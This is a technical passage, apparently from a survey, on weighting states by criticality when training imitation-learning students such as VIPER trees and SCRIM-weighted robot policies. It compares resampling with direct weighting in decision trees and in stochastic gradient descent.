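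Teachers trained only on reward do not have to satisfy this equation. Huang and colleagues point out that this training can make a policy almost deterministic, so that every state seems critical. The size of a tiny probability may then depend mainly on how long the policy was trained.

If a teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the state's weight is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001, the weight is ln(0.5/0.000001), or about 13.1. Resampling therefore draws the second state almost three times as often, although the teacher gives its top two actions nearly equal probability. The student sees many copies of an example whose label is nearly arbitrary.

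The large weight comes entirely from the third action. It would be justified if that action were disastrous, but the action's probability alone doesn't show whether it is. If training had left that probability at 0.0001 instead, the weight would drop to 8.5, though the teacher would behave almost identically. The weight measures the teacher's confidence that the third action is wrong, and that confidence can be high even when the choice affects the score by only one point.

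Huang and colleagues looked for critical states with a teacher that did have a maximum-entropy objective, and found its Q-values more reliable than the entropy of its policy. They argue that this is because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to look random. For example, if the environment clips every action above some limit to the same value, the policy can vary its output above that limit without changing what happens.

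Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured criticality directly. They ran an agent to some point in a game, replaced its next n actions with random ones, and recorded how much reward it lost on average over repeated trials. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities, they compared this loss with the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability, and for agents with a Q-network, with the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value.

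They describe the relationship as noisy and weak. In Pong, the A3C agent scored between 20 and 21 out of 21, but the measured loss did not rise steadily with the agent's log-probability gap. The network seemed to underrate the importance of moments where the gap was between 4 and 8. In Beamrider, a shooting game, even four random actions caused almost no loss at many of the moments with the largest gaps.

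Part of this mismatch comes from the comparison. With n = 1, the loss from a random action is the gap between the agent's value and the average Q-value, not the worst one. Even a perfect worst-case measure would therefore also flag states where a random action usually does no harm.

The gaps still contained some information. In Beamrider, the log-probability gap just before the A3C agent died was among the largest 5% of its gaps in 47% of cases. For the Q-network agent, the Q-value gap was among the largest 5% in 22% of cases. Both figures would be 5% by chance. Because the two agents also learned and played differently, we can't conclude that log-probabilities work better than Q-values.

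### Errors in the estimated Q-values

A teacher's Q-network estimates a value for every action, but some actions appear much more often than others in its training data. *For SALE* (2023) describes the estimate as "effectively a guess" when the data does not include that action in the given state. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting error "extrapolation error" and notes that reweighting the data does not remove it when the relevant actions are absent.

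The errors can also spread. Q-learning adjusts its estimate for an action towards

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. If the network overrates an action in s′ that it has never tried, the maximum picks that action, and the error passes back to the states before it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

An agent that can keep practising will try an action it overrates and discover the mistake, but it will avoid an action it underrates, so only random exploration can correct that error. A worst-case weight depends on the lowest Q-value in the state, which belongs to an action that a competent teacher has no reason to try.

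Taking a minimum makes this worse because it favours whichever action the network underrates most. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest and lowest estimates will be about 3.1 apart on average, so the state will get an average weight of about 3.1 even though the choice of action doesn't matter. The average gap between the highest estimate and the mean would be about 1.5, and between the highest and second highest about 0.5.

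The gap between the best and second-best actions is also vulnerable to estimation error because it can be tiny. For the game Seaquest, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the values of the two best actions, in states worth about 15. A 1% error in the value of one action is almost four times that gap.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that data can leave the values of rejected actions poorly determined. They trained pairs of Q-networks with the same design on the same experience in the same order, but only one network in each pair, the active one, chose the actions. The two networks' values tended to be similar for actions the active network preferred but were less correlated for other actions. Across 57 Atari games, the networks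 disagreed on the best action in more than 75% of states on average.

When Ostrovski and colleagues then let the active network take more random actions during training, the passive network did better relative to the active one, which supports the idea that the missing actions were part of the problem. They also gave the passive network the active network's learning targets, which closed only a small part of the gap. So errors that spread through the targets widened the gap but weren't its main cause.

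A VIPER teacher resembles the active network, which often tests the actions it prefers. But the teacher also has little data on the actions it rejects, and when two networks disagree about the value of such an action, at least one of them is wrong. VIPER also computes weights in states that the student reached, which may be unfamiliar to the teacher. For example, a teacher that never lets the pole lean far over may estimate the value of every action poorly when the student lets it lean that far.

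With a good simulator, we can avoid learned Q-values by playing out each action, as Li did in his second grid world. According to Grushin and colleagues, the simulator must either be able to save and reload a state or be deterministic, so that we can replay the run from the beginning. They also show that the runs can be cut short. If rewards are similar over time, stopping after h steps misses about a fraction γʰ of the loss, so with γ = 0.99, limiting the error to 1% takes 459 steps.

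### Small errors in continuous actions

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, and the worst possible action is rarely a useful guide to how critical a state is. An arm can ruin almost any task at almost any moment by swinging as hard as it can, but a student that copies its teacher fairly well won't do this. It is more likely to misplace the gripper by a few millimetres.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore measure the worst effect of a small error. Their method, SCRIM (State Criticality Measure), defines the criticality of a state as

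C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a),

where a is the teacher's action, δ is a disturbance no larger than a fixed bound ε in any coordinate, and F is a learned value that rises with the chance of failure. The method works as follows:

1. Train a student on the demonstrations by ordinary behaviour cloning, then freeze it.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to add a small disturbance to each of the student's actions so that the task fails. A critic learns F from the same attempts.
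3. At each demonstrated state, add the adversary's disturbance to the teacher's action and record how much F rises.
4. Turn the scores into weights and train a new student.

An attempt counts as −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, so F is close to −1 when the robot is likely to succeed soon. If F is −0.9 for the teacher's action and −0.2 for the disturbed one, the score is 0.7.

Here the student acts after the disturbance, whereas VIPER's cost assumes the teacher does. One reason for the change is practical, since a person who has recorded some demonstrations isn't available to take over in thousands of trial runs. The other is theoretical. The identity behind VIPER sums teacher-based costs over the states the student visits, but it also holds with the roles reversed, summing student-based costs over the states the teacher visits. The reversed version suits recorded demonstrations because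 the dataset contains the teacher's states.

From it, Ciftci and colleagues derive the bound

shortfall ≤ average of [C(s) · (student's error in s)²] / ((1 − γ)ε²) + small terms,

where the average runs over the teacher's states. The bound assumes that value changes smoothly with the action and that the teacher's action is locally the best one for the student's value function. Ciftci and colleagues say that it motivates the method without guaranteeing its performance. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for robots that grasp and push things, whose dynamics the same paper calls nonsmooth. In addition, the critic learns with the adversary still interfering at later steps, so F isn't quite the student's ordinary value.

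SCRIM addresses the problem of missing data by having the adversary carry out its harmful disturbances in the environment, so the critic has data on what happens after the errors it has to evaluate. The critic's values also need to be accurate only near the student's usual actions.

### How well SCRIM finds critical states

In a hammering task, the score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper lines up with the handle. If the gripper is slightly misplaced at this point, it drops the hammer later.

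Ciftci and colleagues also tested the scores by having an adversary disturb the student only at its highest-scoring steps, which made up between 5% and 30% of all steps depending on the task. The success rate fell by 13 percentage points on three tasks and by 20 on the fourth. When the same adversary acted at random steps, the success rate fell by 1 to 6 points.

Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps had almost no effect. The score therefore reflects the worst direction for an error, and a student's real errors may be in less harmful directions. Like VIPER's weight, the score can overstate the harm of a typical mistake.

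The scores also depend on a well-trained critic. With the adversary and critic saved halfway through training, disturbances at high-scoring steps did no more damage than randomly timed ones on three of the four tasks. The half-trained version worked only on the hammering task.

### Weighted training in simulation

To compare SCRIM with other measures, Ciftci and colleagues had to separate which examples get more weight from how unequal the weights are. They standardised each measure's scores to z, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and made each example's sampling probability proportional to exp(z/T). Lowering T concentrates the weight on fewer examples.

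They then adjust T for each measure until all measures have the same effective sample size. For example, four examples with weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (7² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 100/52, or about 1.9, which is 48% of four. In the experiments, the targets ranged from about 41% to 70%, depending on the task.

The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with 100 rollouts (attempts) per policy. It included Karino's variance and Huang's gap between best and average, which Ciftci and colleagues call Q-value discrepancy. Of two simpler measures, one gave more weight to states near the object and the other to states where the teacher moved slowly.

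| Weighting (success, %) | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Distance to object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small actions | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Q-variance | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Q-value discrepancy | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

(A success rate of 44.6% can't come from exactly 100 rollouts, so that entry must have a different basis.)

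Success rates from 100 rollouts are fairly noisy. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such policies has a standard error of about 7. SCRIM beats uniform training by 23 points in stacking and 22 in hammering. These gains are around four standard errors, so luck in the rollouts is unlikely to explain them. Its 8-point gain on the faucet is only slightly more than one standard error. Its average gain of 13 points has a standard error of about 3, while the Q-variance's average gain of less than one point is indistinguishable from zero.

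These calculations account only for random variation between rollouts. Training the same student twice can also give different results, but the table includes no repeated training runs.

SCRIM's results for stacking and the faucet are also the best from a search over settings. With other effective sample sizes, SCRIM-weighted students succeeded 84 to 87% of the time in stacking and 43 to 46% with the faucet, still above uniform training. With other disturbance bounds, the ranges were 73 to 83% and 37 to 42%, so the faucet result sometimes fell below the uniform student's 39%, although Ciftci and colleagues call the performance robust. The other measures were tested at the same effective sample sizes as SCRIM, which may not have suited them best.

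The way the Q-functions were trained may also have hurt the two Q-based measures. Ciftci and colleagues trained them on runs of the frozen student and describe no exploration, but the formulas need values for actions from the whole range. If the critic saw only the student's own actions, most of those values were guesses, and the measures' poor results might reflect the Q-estimates more than the formulas.

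Weighting can hurt a student if it favors the wrong states. When states were weighted by distance to the object, performance dropped from 48.5% to 2.0%. All the weighted students had equally concentrated weights, so the drop comes from which states received the most weight. One likely reason is that a student with little training on distant states never reaches the object properly.

### The null result on peg insertion

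SCRIM didn't help with peg insertion, scoring 25% compared with 26% for uniform training. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to where the original student made its errors. In cube stacking, its errors were larger in more critical states, and weighting flattened this relationship. In peg insertion, the student was already accurate in the critical states, so weighting had no excess error to remove. They conclude that weighting helps only when the student makes larger errors in more critical states.

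This explanation makes sense because weighting only shifts errors between states. It also suggests that, before training a new student, one could quickly check whether the existing student's errors rise with criticality. But the explanation is based mainly on one failed task, and it would be more convincing if it predicted failures in advance.

In this task, both Q-based measures gave the wrong weights and reduced success from 26% without weighting to 10%, a difference of about three standard errors.

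### Keeping a quarter of the data

Ciftci and colleagues also used the scores to discard data. They drew 25% of the demonstrated states without replacement, favouring high scores, and trained an ordinary student on them. Its average success rate was 54.0%, compared with 47.0% when trained on a random 25% of the states and 48.5% when trained uniformly on all of them.

They write that the selected quarter matches or exceeds the full dataset. This is true on average and for three of the tasks, but success in peg insertion fell from 26% to 13%. A random quarter also did slightly better than the full dataset in stacking (73% against 68%), either because many examples are redundant or because of chance. The selected quarter's 7-point advantage over a random quarter is a little more than two standard errors.

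### Tests on a real robot

The final experiments used a Franka Panda arm and π₀.₅, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motions. Ciftci and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 70 demonstrations of stacking cubes and 100 of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. They trained the adversary on the robot itself, with 50 attempts at stacking and 150 at hanging. Weighting by the resulting scores raised the success rate from 56% to 76% in stacking and from 56% to 88% in hanging.

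They also gave the same number of attempts to residual reinforcement learning, which trains a second network to correct the model's actions instead of spoiling them. It reached 60% in stacking and 4% in hanging. Their explanation is that an adversary's job is easier to learn, because many actions break a task and few repair it. In simulation with equal practice, SCRIM also did better on three tasks, though residual learning was slightly ahead in hammering.

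Each robot result comes from only 25 rollouts. The weighted policy succeeded 19 times in stacking and 22 times in hanging, while the unweighted policy succeeded 14 times in each. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time for stacking and 3% for hanging. Across both tasks, the weighted policies succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts and the unweighted ones in 28. This is reasonable evidence that weighting helped these particular policies, but the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

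## Why resample instead of changing the fitting algorithm

Once each state has a weight, VIPER and SCRIM both draw high-weight examples more often and leave the fitting algorithm unchanged. For decision trees, the obvious alternative is to pass the weights directly to the algorithm. The two approaches have the same goal in theory, but they can produce quite different trees.

### The translation theorem

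The theory comes from Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. Suppose that examples (x, y, c) come from a distribution P, where x is the input, y is the correct label and c is the cost of getting the label wrong. Let C be the average cost under P, and define a second distribution in which expensive examples are more common:

P′(x,y,c) = (c / C) · P(x,y,c).

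The translation theorem states that, for any classifier h,

average cost of h under P = C · (error rate of h under P′).

The proof takes one line. Let g be 1 when h gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Then

Σ P(x,y,c) · c · g = C · Σ (c / C) · P(x,y,c) · g = C · Σ P′(x,y,c) · g.

C is the same for every classifier, so the one with the lowest error rate under P′ also has the lowest cost under P. In the earlier example of 90 decisions with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 20, C is 290/100 = 2.9. Always going left has an error rate of 200/290, or 69%, under P′, and 2.9 × 0.69 gives the correct average cost of 2. The VIPER paper leaves C out of its equation.

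The theorem allows only one cost per example, regardless of which wrong label the classifier picks. With more than two actions, it therefore applies to VIPER's upper bound instead of the true loss. (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, later found a way to turn problems with more than two labels into two-label ones.)

The theorem compares the same classifier under two distributions. It doesn't establish which classifier a particular learning algorithm will find, or how well a small sample represents P′.

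### Passing weights or drawing samples

Zadrozny and colleagues describe two ways to use the theorem. If the learner accepts example weights, we can pass it the costs as weights. Otherwise, we can leave the learner unchanged and train it on examples drawn in proportion to their cost. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) had already given similar advice for the simpler case where cost depends only on the example's class.

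Many fitting algorithms that take costs into account already exist. Lomax and Vadera (2013), in *A Survey of Cost-Sensitive Decision Tree Induction Algorithms*, count more than 50 for growing decision trees. Using one means finding or writing an implementation and trusting that it is correct. With resampling, one can keep using a well-tested program and try a new weight formula by changing a few lines of data preparation.

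However, passing weights to an existing program has the same advantages if the program accepts them, and many do. The *VIPER* code page lists as a requirement scikit-learn, a Python library whose tree learner accepts an optional weight for each example, so Bastani and colleagues could probably have passed their weights directly. The independent programmer who reproduced VIPER did this with one extra argument in the call that fits the tree.

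Resampling has no special advantage in verification either, since verification needs only the finished tree. The programmer checked the weighted tree with the Z3 solver in about 38 seconds on a laptop. That tree was considerably larger than the original, but the programmer also used a different teacher and different settings, so we can't attribute its size to the weights.

The strongest remaining argument for resampling is that it works with any classifier, including one that does not accept weights. This matters for some tree learners but not for CART, which does. Resampling can also save training time, because the set of collected states grows with every round of DAgger, while a sample can stay the same size.

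### How CART uses weights

CART grows a tree one test at a time, scoring each possible test by how mixed the labels are on the two sides. With two actions, if a share p of the examples in a node are labelled "left", the node's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. CART picks the test with the lowest average impurity, weighted by the size of each side.

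With weights, p becomes a share of the node's total weight, and the size of each side becomes the sum of its weights. The scikit-learn documentation likewise replaces every count with a weighted sum in its formula for deciding whether a split reduces impurity enough. In this calculation, one example with a weight of 20 has the same effect as 20 copies of it.

Weights can change a split. Suppose two tests are available for the 90 light examples, labelled "left", and the 10 heavy ones, labelled "right". Test A separates four heavy examples from the rest, and Test B separates 45 light examples from the rest.

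| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed side | 90 light, 6 heavy | 45 light, 10 heavy |
| Average Gini, no weights | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average Gini, with weights | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Lowest possible cost after the split | 90 | 45 |

Without weights, CART chooses Test A and labels the mixed side "left", because the 90 "left" examples there outnumber the 6 others. Those six errors cost 120 in total. With weights, CART chooses Test B and labels the mixed side "right", which reduces the total cost to 45.

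CART doesn't directly minimise the 0-1 loss in the translation theorem. Suppose a node has 80 examples labelled "left" and 20 labelled "right", and a test separates 40 of the "left" examples from the rest. Both branches still predict "left", so the tree makes the same 20 errors, but the average Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.27. CART would make this split, although it would be no improvement under a rule that counted errors. The split may still be useful because it could allow a better one further down the tree.

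So two training sets can give every tree the same expected loss and still lead CART to different trees. One reason is that the Gini impurity isn't a simple average over examples. If n random draws land in a node, the expected impurity of those draws is

2p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/n),

where p is the true weighted share. With only five draws, the node looks 20% purer than it is, so resampling makes small nodes look better than they would with exact weights. The other reason is that CART is greedy. If two tests are almost equally good at the top of the tree, a slightly different sample can reverse their order. CART never reconsiders a split, so everything below it may change as well.

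### How much costs affect a tree

Older research suggests that costs may have little effect on which splits a tree learner chooses. Drummond and Holte (2000), in *Exploiting the Cost (In)sensitivity of Decision Tree Splitting Criteria*, compared four impurity measures: error count, Gini, entropy and DKM, which is 2√(p(1 − p)) for two classes. They first tested them on an artificial problem with one feature, where the best place to split depends on the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. When they changed the ratio, the split chosen by error count moved to the new best place. The split chosen by Gini moved much less, the one chosen by entropy barely moved, and the one chosen by DKM didn't move at all.

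Costs don't change how DKM ranks tests. For each side of a test, DKM takes the square root of the product of the "left" and "right" weights, and the average score adds up these two terms. Making every "right" example 20 times heavier multiplies both terms by √20, so the order of the tests stays the same. In the example above, Test B scores better under DKM with or without weights.

Drummond and Holte then ran C4.5, another standard greedy tree learner, on six real datasets with twelve cost ratios from 1:60 to 60:1, which they applied through C4.5's example weights. With DKM, the first split was the same for nearly every ratio, while with Gini it differed for many of them. DKM still performed about as well as the other measures or better, and its insensitivity to cost clearly hurt performance on only one dataset, about appendicitis.

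They conclude that costs mainly affect pruning, in which the algorithm removes branches that don't seem worth keeping. The clearest example is a diabetes dataset, where the DKM trees responded little to the cost ratio before pruning but a lot afterwards. Pruning often had a much smaller effect on the other datasets, where the trees had fewer branches to remove.

Elkan concludes more broadly from this work that reweighting probably has little influence on how a tree grows, whatever the impurity measure. This seems too strong for CART, since Drummond and Holte found that reweighting often changed even the first split when Gini was used. But a different first split doesn't necessarily lead to a better tree, so Elkan may still be right about the effect on performance.

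Elkan recommends fitting the classifier to the original data and using the costs only afterwards, to pick the label with the lowest expected cost for each input given the classifier's estimated probabilities. If wrongly going left costs 20 times as much as wrongly going right, then going right has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of "right" is above 1/21, or about 5%.

For a tree, this means growing it without weights and then relabelling the leaves. In the table's example, CART without weights chooses Test A, and relabelling its mixed side "right" lowers the cost from 120 to 90. Test B allows a cost of 45, but relabelling can't change which test the tree uses. Even without weights, DKM would choose Test B, and relabelling would then lower the cost to 45.

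Relabelling is also more reliable in large leaves. A leaf with three examples gives a poor estimate of a 5% probability, and Elkan says such estimates need smoothing, which pulls them away from 0 and 1.

Both papers assume one cost per class, which is the main problem with applying their results to imitation. In VIPER, two states labelled "left" can have very different weights. If most of the heavily weighted "left" states lie on one side of a test, the weights no longer multiply both terms of the DKM score by the same factor, so they can change even DKM's preferred split. We should therefore expect weights to influence VIPER's splits more than they did in Drummond and Holte's experiments. A depth limit, like the one in the Pong experiments, may also leave little to prune, in which case the weights would affect the tree mainly through its splits and leaf labels.

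### What a random draw costs

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in a dataset even before any resampling. For the 90 light and 10 heavy examples, the effective sample size is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 20)² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 20²) = 84,100 / 4,090 ≈ 21.

The 100 examples are worth about as much as 21 equally weighted ones, because ten of them have most of the total weight. Direct weighting causes the same loss, but resampling also adds randomness from the draw.

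The simplest method is sampling with replacement, where each draw can pick any example, even one already drawn. A hundred draws contain about 69 copies of the ten heavy examples on average, or almost seven copies each. The number of heavy draws varies between samples, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The other 31 draws cover only about 26 of the 90 light examples, leaving about 64 out of the tree's training data.

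Repeated copies of an example can defeat a common safeguard against overfitting. Many tree learners require each leaf to contain a minimum number of examples, to avoid rules based on a single odd case. Suppose the minimum is five. A given heavy example has about an 83% chance of appearing in the sample at least five times, enough for its copies to fill a leaf on their own. If the teacher chose badly in that state, the tree can end up with a leaf based only on that mistake.

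Direct weighting handles this better, at least in scikit-learn, where the usual minimum is a number of examples, regardless of weight. A heavy example counts as one, so the leaf needs four others. The library also has a minimum based on the share of total weight, which brings the problem back. If that minimum is 5%, a leaf needs a weight of 14.5, and one heavy example, with a weight of 20, is enough to meet it.

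Copies can also distort pruning. If someone holds back part of the resampled data to test which branches are useful, copies of the same example may end up in both parts, and a branch that has only memorised that example will seem to work. Setting aside the test examples before resampling prevents this.

### Rejection sampling and costing

Zadrozny and colleagues propose rejection sampling as a way to avoid copies. It considers each example once and keeps it with probability

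w / z,

where w is its weight and z is at least as large as the highest weight. With z = 20, the sample always keeps the ten heavy examples and keeps each light one with a probability of 1/20. The result has 10 + 90/20 = 14.5 examples on average. About 69% of them are heavy, as the translation theorem requires.

If the original examples are independent draws from P, the ones kept after resampling are independent draws from P′. An ordinary classifier can then be trained on the independent examples it was designed for, and any guarantee about its error rate becomes a guarantee about cost. Sampling with replacement doesn't produce independent draws from P′ because it repeats examples, and the copies add no new information. In imitation learning, however, consecutive states in an episode are usually similar, so the original examples are not independent.

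However, rejection sampling discards most of the data, and a single extreme weight can make this much worse. If one heavy example had a weight of 200 instead of 20, z would have to be 200, and the expected sample would shrink from 14.5 examples to 2.35. This is a serious concern when the weights come from estimated Q-values, because badly underestimating the value of one action could produce such a weight. Capping the weights would keep more examples, but the sample would no longer follow P′ exactly.

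Zadrozny and colleagues recover the lost data by repeating the procedure, training a classifier on each sample and averaging the results, a method they call costing. With 100 samples, each light example appears five times on average and has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once. Training many classifiers can still be fast because each sample is small. Rejection sampling is now available in standard software, including the Python library described in Empulse's *Cost-Proportionate Sampling*.

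### The 2003 experiments

Zadrozny and colleagues compared these methods on two direct-mail datasets. In KDD-98, a charity must decide whom to ask for a donation. Each letter costs $0.68, and about 5% of people give. Skipping a donor loses the donation minus the postage, while writing to anyone else wastes $0.68, so a few generous donors have by far the largest weights. DMEF-2 involves a similar decision for a catalogue company.

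With the weights applied directly, C4.5's profit on the KDD-98 test set was only about $100, while naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, made over $12,000 with the same weights. Sampling with replacement caused C4.5 to overfit badly, with much higher profits on the training data than on the test data. Costing with 200 rejection samples raised C4.5's profit on the KDD-98 test set to about $15,000. On DMEF-2, its profit was about $500 with direct weights and about $37,500 with costing.

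All these methods aim at the same expected cost, so the translation theorem can't explain the differences. They must come from how C4.5 responds to each kind of data, which means that a learner that accepts weights doesn't necessarily use them well. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree down to a single node. Something similar may have happened here, though we can't tell from the profits alone.

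Part of costing's advantage probably comes from averaging many trees, which usually improves predictions with or without costs because the trees' individual errors partly cancel out. A fairer test of resampling would compare costing with an average of many trees trained directly on weighted examples.

Costing is also a poor fit for VIPER's purpose, because a vote among 200 trees is much harder to read and verify than a single small tree. VIPER keeps only the best tree from all its rounds, which gives some protection against an unlucky sample. However, the examples left out of that tree's sample can influence it only through the states that earlier trees helped to collect.

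### Tree learners that cannot take weights

The case for resampling is stronger when the learner searches for the best possible tree instead of growing one greedily. *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees* (Behrouz, Rudin and colleagues, 2022) studies one such learner, GOSDT, which stores which examples a tree gets wrong as strings of zeros and ones because a computer can count these very quickly. Weights that can take any value require multiplication instead, which makes GOSDT up to about 100 times slower.

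Behrouz and colleagues compare direct weighting with two alternatives, duplication and sampling with replacement. Duplication scales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each example that many times. It was faster than direct weighting as long as the enlarged dataset was less than 100 times the original size, and it lost little accuracy. Sampling was the fastest of the three methods but the least accurate.

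For the 90 light and 10 heavy examples, duplication can match the weights exactly. One copy of each light example and 20 copies of each heavy one make a dataset of 290 examples. But if we allow at most five copies per example, each light example should get a quarter of a copy, which rounds to zero. All 90 light examples are then dropped, and the tree learns to go right everywhere. Duplication therefore works best when the weights don't differ too much, and VIPER's weights can differ a lot.

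Sampling avoids the rounding problem but needs enough draws. For a single tree chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate in S draws differs from its true weighted error rate by at least ε is no more than

2 exp(−2Sε²).

(Behrouz and colleagues print this bound with S dividing ε² instead of multiplying it, which would mean that more draws make the estimate less reliable. That version applies to the total number of errors, not the error rate.) With 100 draws, the bound on the probability of being off by at least 10 percentage points is 27%. With 1,000 draws, the bound for being off by at least 5 points is about 1.3%. These figures are too low for a learner that picks its tree after seeing the sample, because it may pick one that looks better on that sample than it is.

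Shar and Lecuyer, in *Weighted Optimal Decision Trees*, propose a compromise that removes much of the randomness. They calculate how many copies each example should have, always include the whole-number part, and add one more copy with a probability equal to the remaining fraction. In a sample of about 100, each heavy example should have 6.9 copies, so it gets six and has a 90% chance of a seventh. Each light example has a 34% chance of appearing once. The standard deviation of the number of heavy copies drops from 4.6 to about 1. However, copies of a single heavy example can still fill a small leaf.

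The experiments used artificial data, and the results were mixed. One test used 1,500 points arranged in rings, with one class weighted three times as heavily as the other. With samples three times the size of the dataset, the weighted error was 9.1% for the new method and 18.7% for ordinary sampling. With samples 100 times the size of the dataset, ordinary sampling did better, at 5.5% against 9.1%. Such a large difference is surprising, because both methods should reproduce the weights closely at that size. On a dataset with many mislabelled points, the two methods performed almost identically.

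Passing the weights directly to CART avoids this sampling noise. VIPER's resampling step is therefore hard to justify as a general rule for trees, but it is still useful for a learner that can't accept weights or handles them badly. Anyone using CART could compare the two methods with little effort by growing trees both ways from the same collected states and comparing their rewards over several random seeds.

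## Resampling and loss weighting in neural networks

For decision trees, passing the weights to the algorithm avoids the noise of a random draw, but neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which already draws examples at random. At each step, it picks an example or a small batch and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the network's parameters the opposite way, by a distance that depends on the gradient and the learning rate. A cost weight can change either how often an example is drawn or how far the parameters move when it is.

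### The same average step

Suppose example i has weight wᵢ and gradient gᵢ, and the average weight of the N examples is w̄.

- With loss weighting, each example comes up with probability 1/N, and the step follows (wᵢ/w̄) · gᵢ.
- With resampling, example i comes up with probability wᵢ/(Nw̄), and the step follows gᵢ.

Resampling and loss weighting give the same average step, because multiplying each example's probability by its gradient gives wᵢgᵢ/(Nw̄) in both cases. This equivalence requires a fresh draw at every step, whereas VIPER draws one sample and grows a whole tree on it.

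The two methods take very different individual steps. Of the earlier 100 examples, 90 have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 20. If every gradient has a length of 1, loss weighting makes one step in ten 6.9 times the normal length and the others about a third of it. With resampling, every step has the normal length, but 69% of them come from heavy examples. The average squared length is 4.9 with loss weighting and 1 with resampling. The 4.9 equals the number of examples divided by the effective sample size.

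Resampling isn't always less noisy than loss weighting, though. Once the student fits the heavy examples well, their gradients are close to zero, and most of the noise comes from the light examples. Loss weighting shrinks the steps on light examples, so its average squared step length falls to 0.11, compared with 0.31 for resampling.

### Leaving the better minimum

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, show how this noise can change where training ends. Their example has a single parameter, θ, and two groups of examples. The loss for group 1 is a parabola for θ below 0, with its lowest point at θ = −1, and is flat for θ above 0. The loss for group 2 is the mirror image, with its lowest point at θ = 1.

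Group 1 makes up 40% of the population and group 2 the other 60%, so θ = 1 is the better minimum, but the training data is 90% group 1 and 10% group 2. To correct this, loss weighting multiplies the loss on group 1 examples by 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and the loss on group 2 examples by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Resampling instead draws from group 1 40% of the time and from group 2 60% of the time.

An and colleagues call a minimum stable if the average squared distance from it doesn't grow. Let η be the learning rate, and let a and f be the population share and sampling share of the group whose minimum it is. The conditions are

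- resampling: (1 − ηa)² + η²a(1 − a) ≤ 1
- loss weighting: (1 − ηa)² + η²f(1 − f)(a/f)² ≤ 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the average squared distance changes at each step. With η = 0.5, the factors are

| | Better minimum (θ = 1) | Worse minimum (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Loss weighting | 1.30 | 0.64 |

Only loss weighting at the better minimum breaks the condition. Near θ = 1, group 1 has no gradient, so nine steps in ten leave θ unchanged. When a step samples group 2, the weight of 6 makes the step three times the distance to the minimum, and θ lands twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, θ moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which takes about 50 steps on average. Below zero, only group 1 has a gradient, so θ settles at −1 and never returns.

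With resampling, 60% of the steps near θ = 1 halve the distance to 1 and the rest do nothing, so θ stays there. But θ would also stay at −1 if it started near −1. In this example, resampling keeps a good solution but doesn't help find it.

The two conditions simplify to η ≤ 2 for resampling and η · (a/f) ≤ 2 for loss weighting, so the largest weight limits the learning rate. A learning rate below 1/3 would make both minima stable here.

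A low learning rate isn't always enough. An and colleagues give a second example with V-shaped losses and a learning rate of 0.12. A loss-weighted run that starts near the better minimum eventually jumps to the worse one, while a resampled run stays near the better one. With loss weighting, the variance of the gradient is about 3.2 around the better minimum and 0.02 around the worse one, so the run leaves the better one much more easily. With resampling, the variance is about 0.24 around both. However, the theory for this example describes long-term behavior, and at a very low learning rate a jump could take longer than any practical training run.

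These results depend on strong assumptions. The main examples have one parameter, two groups that barely affect each other's minimum, and one example per step. If each step averaged two random examples, the factor of 1.30 would fall to about 0.90, and loss weighting would be stable. Most networks train on batches much larger than two, although more extreme weights would need larger batches. The weights in An and colleagues' paper correct for a biased sample, not for differences in cost, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The same ratio of weights would arise if an error in 10% of states cost 13.5 times as much as an error elsewhere.

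They also compared the methods on real data. One network predicted which bank customers would sign up for a deposit, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. It was scored on the chance that it ranked a random subscriber above a random non-subscriber. Averaged over ten runs, the score was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.928 with neither. In a test on house prices, resampling had a 12 to 15% lower squared error than loss weighting.

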